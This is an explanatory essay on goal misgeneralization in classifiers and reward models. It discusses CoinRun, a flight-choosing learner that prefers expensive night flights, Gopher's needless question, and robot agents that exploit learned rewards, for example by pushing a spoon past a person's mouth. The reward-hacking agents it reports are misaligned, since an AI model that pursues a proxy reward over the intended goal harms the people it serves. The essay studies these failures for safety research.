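The researchers tested on 50,000 levels, so luck in the choice of levels can't explain the gap, but they give no results for repeated training runs. The ACE agents also had extra practice in the new levels, which the ordinary agent did not. A fairer comparison would give another agent the same practice with "go right" as its reward. However, the researchers show the ACE agent turning back for a coin it had jumped over, while the ordinary agent kept jumping against the wall. Extra practice at going right wouldn't explain why the ACE agent turned back.

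Outside checking has been limited. The 2023 paper calls ACE proprietary and doesn't explain how it works, so nobody could have repeated the experiment from the paper alone. The paper's scores also differ from those of Langosco and colleagues. According to a footnote, a member of that group confirmed that they had used a different baseline and said the new scoring seemed reasonable, though this was not a replication. The 2025 paper explains ACE for two-label image and text classifiers, but its experiments don't include CoinRun.

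Even so, the result is decent evidence that the method carries over from labels to actions, because the first half of the task was still classification. ACE sorted images into rewarding and unrewarding, much as it would sort happy and sad faces, and further training produced an agent that acted on the interpretation the person chose. If the person had chosen "go right", the same training would presumably have produced an agent that ran past coins. A proxy learned by a classifier can therefore become an agent's goal once the classifier supplies the reward. A sceptic could accept that and still say that only the agent has a goal.

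### Use since 2022

HappyFaces doesn't seem to have become a standard test. Commenters discussed holding a hackathon with mix rates of 10% and 50%, and a post in January 2023 later linked to HappyFaces when announcing a hackathon on ambiguity and changing conditions. But when Daniels and colleagues compared ACE with its rivals in 2025, HappyFaces wasn't among their six datasets. They used bird pictures with all the exceptions removed from training, as Lee and colleagues had done. Another commenter had suggested this under the announcement as an equally hard but more natural test.

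*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) uses a design close to that of HappyFaces. Its images are photographs of smiling and unsmiling celebrities, with a watermark in the corner whose opacity is correlated with the expression. The study treats a classifier's reliance on the watermark as a spurious correlation rather than goal misgeneralization.

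## A flight-booking assistant and other systems whose labels are choices

Some classifiers pick an option that a person or another program then acts on, such as a flight to book or the better of two answers, whereas nothing further happens to the animal sorter's label "camel". Because these classifiers' labels are choices, they are a good test of the sceptic's premise that the label space fixes what a classifier can do.

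### Choosing a flight

In Appendix A of *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues describe a learner that picks one flight from a list. It scores each flight by weighting three features (cost, stops and night travel) and picks the one with the highest score. The learner is trained only for accuracy, so a pick counts as right if it's the flight the user wanted.

The intended weights are [−1, −5, −3]. All three are negative because the user dislikes high prices, night flights and, most of all, stops. The learned weights, [1, −5, 2], also penalise stops but favour expensive flights and night flights. Both sets of weights satisfy all four constraints in the training data.

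Some made-up flights show how this can happen. Cost is in hundreds of dollars, and "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 for a day flight.

| List | Flight | Cost | Stops | Night | Intended score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | A | 4 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| Training 1 | B | 3 | 1 | 0 | −8 | −2 |
| Training 1 | C | 5 | 1 | 1 | −13 | 2 |
| Training 2 | D | 3 | 1 | 1 | −11 | 0 |
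| Training 2 | E | 2 | 2 | 0 | −12 | −8 |
| Training 2 | F | 4 | 2 | 1 | −17 | −4 |
| Test | G | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Test | H | 3 | 0 | 1 | −6 | 5 |
| Test | I | 6 | 0 | 1 | −9 | 8 |

Flight C, for example, scores −5 − 5 − 3 = −13 with the intended weights and 5 − 5 + 2 = 2 with the learned ones.

The user wants A from one training list and D from the other, so A must score higher than B and C, and D must score higher than E and F. Both sets of weights meet these four constraints. In the test, the user wants G, but the learned weights give the highest score to I, the worst flight on the list.

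In both training lists, the flight the user wanted had fewer stops than the others. Fix the weight on stops at −5, and let c and n be the weights on cost and night travel. The four constraints then reduce to

−5 < c < 5 and −5 < c + n < 5.

Both the intended weights (c = −1, c + n = −4) and the learned weights (c = 1, c + n = 3) fit, so nothing here determines whether the user likes or dislikes high prices. Because the test flights are all nonstop, the choice among them depends only on the two weights that training did not determine.

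A learner with the intended weights and one with the learned weights have the same label space and give the same labels throughout training. The label space therefore determines which answers are possible but not which one the learner will prefer. The flight learner's labels, unlike the animal sorter's, refer to options with attributes, so its three weights also rank flights it has never encountered.

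The task also takes very little skill. The features are given as numbers, and the learner only has to add them up and pick the flight with the largest total. It does this correctly in the test, so it would be odd to call its choice of flight I a capability failure. The quick-tuning test is less informative for such a simple learner, because learning three weights from scratch takes hardly more work than correcting them.

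### How bad was the choice?

Accuracy records the choice of flight I as one ordinary error. It would record the choice of H in the same way, although H costs half as much and the user would mind it less. A graded score could use regret, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues used to train game agents:

regret = U(best) − U(chosen),

where U is the intended score. Choosing H gives a regret of −2 − (−6) = 4, and choosing I gives 7. A learner that picked at random would have an average regret of (0 + 4 + 7)/3 ≈ 3.7.

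One list isn't enough to rule out guessing, because a guesser picks the worst of three flights a third of the time. Over ten such lists, a guesser has only a 1 in 59,049 chance of picking the worst flight every time. A learner that always picked the middle flight would have the same 0% accuracy as one that always picked the worst, but much lower regret.

Regret doesn't show which wrong target a learner has learned, because one that selected only for high prices would also choose flight I. To narrow down the target, a tester would need lists in which the expensive flights leave during the day. Calculating regret also requires knowing how much the user would mind each flight, whereas accuracy requires only the user's favourite.

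### A model that asked "What's 6?"

Language models spend most of their training as classifiers. The input is a stretch of text, the label space is a vocabulary of tokens (words and pieces of words), and the correct label is the token that comes next. Training minimizes

−Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. Developers commonly train image classifiers on the same kind of error.

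Shah, Varma and colleagues tested Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, on evaluating arithmetic expressions. They prompted it with ten example dialogues, each about an expression with two unknowns whose values the model had to request. When they gave it an expression with no unknowns, it replied, "What's 6?"

"Ask for whatever is missing, then answer" and "ask something, then answer" both fit the ten examples. An expression with no unknowns distinguishes between them, and on that input the model's behaviour fitted the second, unintended reading. It asked a pointless but well-formed question about the value of a number already in the expression. The fact that it asked at all is evidence about the target, while the wording of the question is some evidence of skill. A single label from the animal sorter can't provide both kinds of evidence.

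The ten examples were in the prompt, so they didn't change the model's weights. It is fair to say that Gopher simply did what its training rewarded, which was to continue text in a likely way. After ten dialogues in which the answer follows a question, another question is a likely continuation. But the behaviour is still a failure under Shah, Varma and colleagues' definition, which depends on whether the behaviour fits some task other than the intended one. That task could be "continue the pattern".

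### Training by classification and testing by classification

"Supervised classification" can describe how a system learns or how researchers test it, and the two can differ. Gopher learned by classifying tokens, but researchers let it write any reply when they tested it. Each token it wrote became part of its next input, so the test was not a one-step task, and the one-step argument about image classifiers doesn't directly apply.

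Suppose researchers had instead tested Gopher on a benchmark with fixed answers. If the model had to choose from four numbers, it couldn't have asked a question and might have picked the right number every time. If they let it converse but marked only the final number, a needless question might not have lowered its score. If they marked the opening reply, "What's 6?" would have counted as one wrong answer, just like an arithmetic mistake. The model would be the same in all three cases, but none of the scores would show its unintended habit of asking needless questions.

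Conversely, researchers could test the CoinRun agent, which learned by reinforcement, on single screenshots and mark its next move right or wrong. They would have labels and an accuracy score, but they would lose most of the evidence that made CoinRun convincing. The sceptic's argument about accuracy therefore applies to this kind of test, however the system was trained, and isn't a reason to think that systems trained on labelled examples can't have misgeneralized goals.

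### Reward models

A reward model is a classifier that developers build to supply another system's objective. People compare two options, such as two chatbot answers or two recordings of a robot, and label the better one. The reward model learns to predict these labels by giving each option a number r. The Bradley-Terry formula turns two such numbers into a probability:

P(B is preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

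If r(B) exceeds r(A) by 2, the probability is about 0.88. Developers then train an agent to maximize r.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when a reward model has learned a proxy. They used three simulated tasks, in which a robot arm reaches for a target, feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch. Each task had a known true reward, which they used to label 52,326 pairs of recordings. They tested the reward models on 1,770 pairs made from 60 other recordings. They then trained one agent on the learned reward and a reference agent on the true reward.

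| Task | Reward model's test accuracy (%) | Learned reward, agent / reference | True reward, agent / reference | Success, agent / reference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6 | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10.0 / 82.7 |
| Feeding | 97.6 | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60.3 / 99.0 |
| Scratching | 92.8 | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1.3 / 97.0 |

The reward models did well on the held-out pairs, but the agents trained on them did badly at the real tasks. In every task, the agent earned more of the learned reward than the reference agent did. The agents were therefore good at what they had learned to pursue, so poor training can't explain their poor performance on the real tasks. The researchers could compute the learned reward directly, which gives much clearer evidence of the agents' target than inferring it from behaviour.

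In the feeding task, the reward model learned to favour a low signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of a short distance. Suppose a spoon 10 centimetres in front of the mouth counts as +10, one at the mouth as 0, and one 10 centimetres behind it as −10. As long as the spoon stays in front, a lower number always means a shorter distance. Nearly all the recordings showed the spoon in front, so using the signed difference didn't noticeably lower test accuracy. But an agent that minimizes this number will push the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. As with the flights, the training comparisons didn't determine the direction of a preference that mattered later.

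The reaching task is less clear. The reward model correctly ranked a folded arm below an arm that had reached its target, yet it gave a very high score to a folded arm that was spinning fast. Speed and reward were slightly correlated in the recordings, and the agent spun the arm far faster than any arm in them. The spinning arm resembles an adversarial image, since the agent's training searched for whatever would raise the score. The agent spun competently, but the reward model may have given the high score because it malfunctioned at unfamiliar speeds, not because it consistently scored speed highly.

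A reward model that lacks skill can also produce a skilful agent with the wrong target. In another comparison on the feeding task, Tien and colleagues hid the food from a reward model. The agent trained on it moved the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded only 4.0% of the time, against 97.3% when the reward model could observe everything relevant. This is a capability failure in the classifier, because without information about the food it couldn't learn to reward keeping the food on the spoon.

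Tien and colleagues distinguish their results from goal misgeneralization, which they say requires the true reward to be present throughout training. Their agents never received the true reward and pursued the one they were given. If anything misgeneralized a goal in the feeding task, it was the reward model, which learned the wrong preference from correct labels. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) treats reward confusion and goal misgeneralization as more closely related. It describes reward confusion as a reward model's reliance on spurious correlations, and notes that this can make agents optimize for incorrect goals, with CoinRun as its example.

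Held-out accuracy also poorly predicted which reward model would produce the best behaviour. When Tien and colleagues added noise to the preferences, some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%, which were trained on less data.

A reward model with weak classification scores can still be useful. Nait El Barj and Sautory (*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, 2024) trained a maze agent with the cheese always in or near the top right corner. They then had GPT-4 compare recordings of the agent in mazes with the cheese elsewhere, trained a reward model on those comparisons, and used the reward model to finish training the agent in the original mazes. The reward model's average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was only 0.38 out of 1 across five classes. Rare classes lowered the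 average, though, and when the reward model scored one recording clearly higher, it agreed with GPT-4 at least 95% of the time.

The method improved the agent's results in unfamiliar mazes for seven sizes of the region where the cheese could appear in training. It didn't help at size 1, where the cheese and the corner were indistinguishable. So even a reward model with some information about the intended target may not help if the agent's own training never separates that target from the proxy.

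### Does benchmark accuracy predict what a reward model teaches?

Developers of language models choose among reward models partly by their accuracy on public benchmarks. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built one such benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, in which a reward model usually has to pick the one correct answer out of four. They then compared reward models' scores on it with how well the models performed in two uses.

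In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. With 16 answers per prompt, benchmark scores predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes to earn more reward. Across 17 reward models used this way, the benchmark only roughly identified the weakest ones. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good language models. Some of the top scorers led to much worse ones because they came from a different base model than the language model in training. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training.

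The flight example suggests one reason for the difference. In best-of-N sampling, the reward model chooses from a fixed list of answers, and the benchmark tests much the same skill. Reinforcement learning changes the list, because the language model learns to produce more of whatever scores well, including answers unlike any in the benchmark. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) adds that a reward model scores only the current language model's outputs during this training, so its accuracy on other models' outputs may be misleading. Neither point establishes that the bad teachers in *RewardBench 2* had learned a proxy, since they may just have been less accurate on unfamiliar text.

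*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence about proxies, from reward models that write out their reasons before choosing between two answers. In the paper's illustration, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and one answer is kind while the other is cold. The reward model correctly prefers the kind answer, but its stated reason is that the answer uses a bulleted list. Accuracy counts this choice as correct, just as it would count a correct "wolf" label that a classifier based on the snow.

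They compared two reward models on three benchmarks, then used each to train the same language model. An AI judge, Gemini 3 Pro, checked the stated reasons against reference explanations.

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the three benchmarks (%) | 74.1, 87.9, 65.2 | 74.7, 88.5, 65.1 |
| Correct choices with unsound reasons (%) | 40.0, 20.1, 36.9 | 59.0, 36.7, 62.4 |
| Language model trained on it | Kept improving | Became much worse |

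The reward rose steadily in both training runs, so a developer could not have spotted the problem with RRM-32B from either its benchmark accuracy or the reward curve. Across the reward models that Lai and colleagues used for training, accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the resulting language model, while the share of choices with both a correct label and a sound reason correlated at 0.92 to 0.96.

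These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, several of which the researchers trained themselves. The accuracies were also close together (73% to 76% on one benchmark), which makes a strong correlation harder to find. A model's written reason also may not be what determined its choice. Still, an intervention by Lai and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When they trained Qwen3-14B to get more labels right, its accuracy on one benchmark rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct choices with unsound reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. When they rewarded it only if both the label was right and the reason was sound, that share fell to 29.2% and accuracy reached 76.3%. A language model trained with this last version as its reward model averaged 61.7 on eight tests, compared with 59.4 for one trained with the labels-only version.

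### Does the goal appear only when something acts?

A sceptic could reply that there is no goal until someone trains an agent on the reward model. The robot arm has a goal, but it is an agent, and everyone already agreed that agents can have the wrong goal. On this view, a faulty classifier can give an agent a bad goal without having any goal itself.

This is plausible for reward models, where separate networks do the scoring and the acting, but it's harder to defend for the flight learner. The only thing that acts on its label might be a customer who clicks "book", or a few lines of code that book the flight automatically, and neither prefers expensive night flights. The choice of flight would change if the weights were replaced, but not if the booking code were. So the mistaken preference is in the weights before anyone books anything.

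The sceptic could answer that a preference isn't a goal. A restaurant guide ranks restaurants without trying to get anyone to eat at them. Similarly, the flight learner doesn't look for ways to get more night flights onto the list, whereas the CoinRun agent finds ways around obstacles. This difference is real, and MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives it some support, because it doesn't count a system as goal-directed toward something the system can't influence. The learner can influence only its own answers unless it is connected to the booking code, which lets it influence which flight the customer takes. Connecting a classifier to something that acts can therefore change what its goal could be about, even though its ranking of the options stays the same.

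A test can also detect the wrong ranking before anything acts on it. A list of nonstop flights would expose the flight learner's error, and a comparison between a spoon at the mouth and a spoon behind the head would expose the feeding model's. Either could be an item in an ordinary classification benchmark, but it is hard to know which items to include. Tien and colleagues found theirs by training an agent on the learned reward, which led it to situations where the learned and true rewards disagreed. Recordings of that agent, paired with recordings of the reference agent, distinguish the two rewards, and the original test set lacked such pairs.
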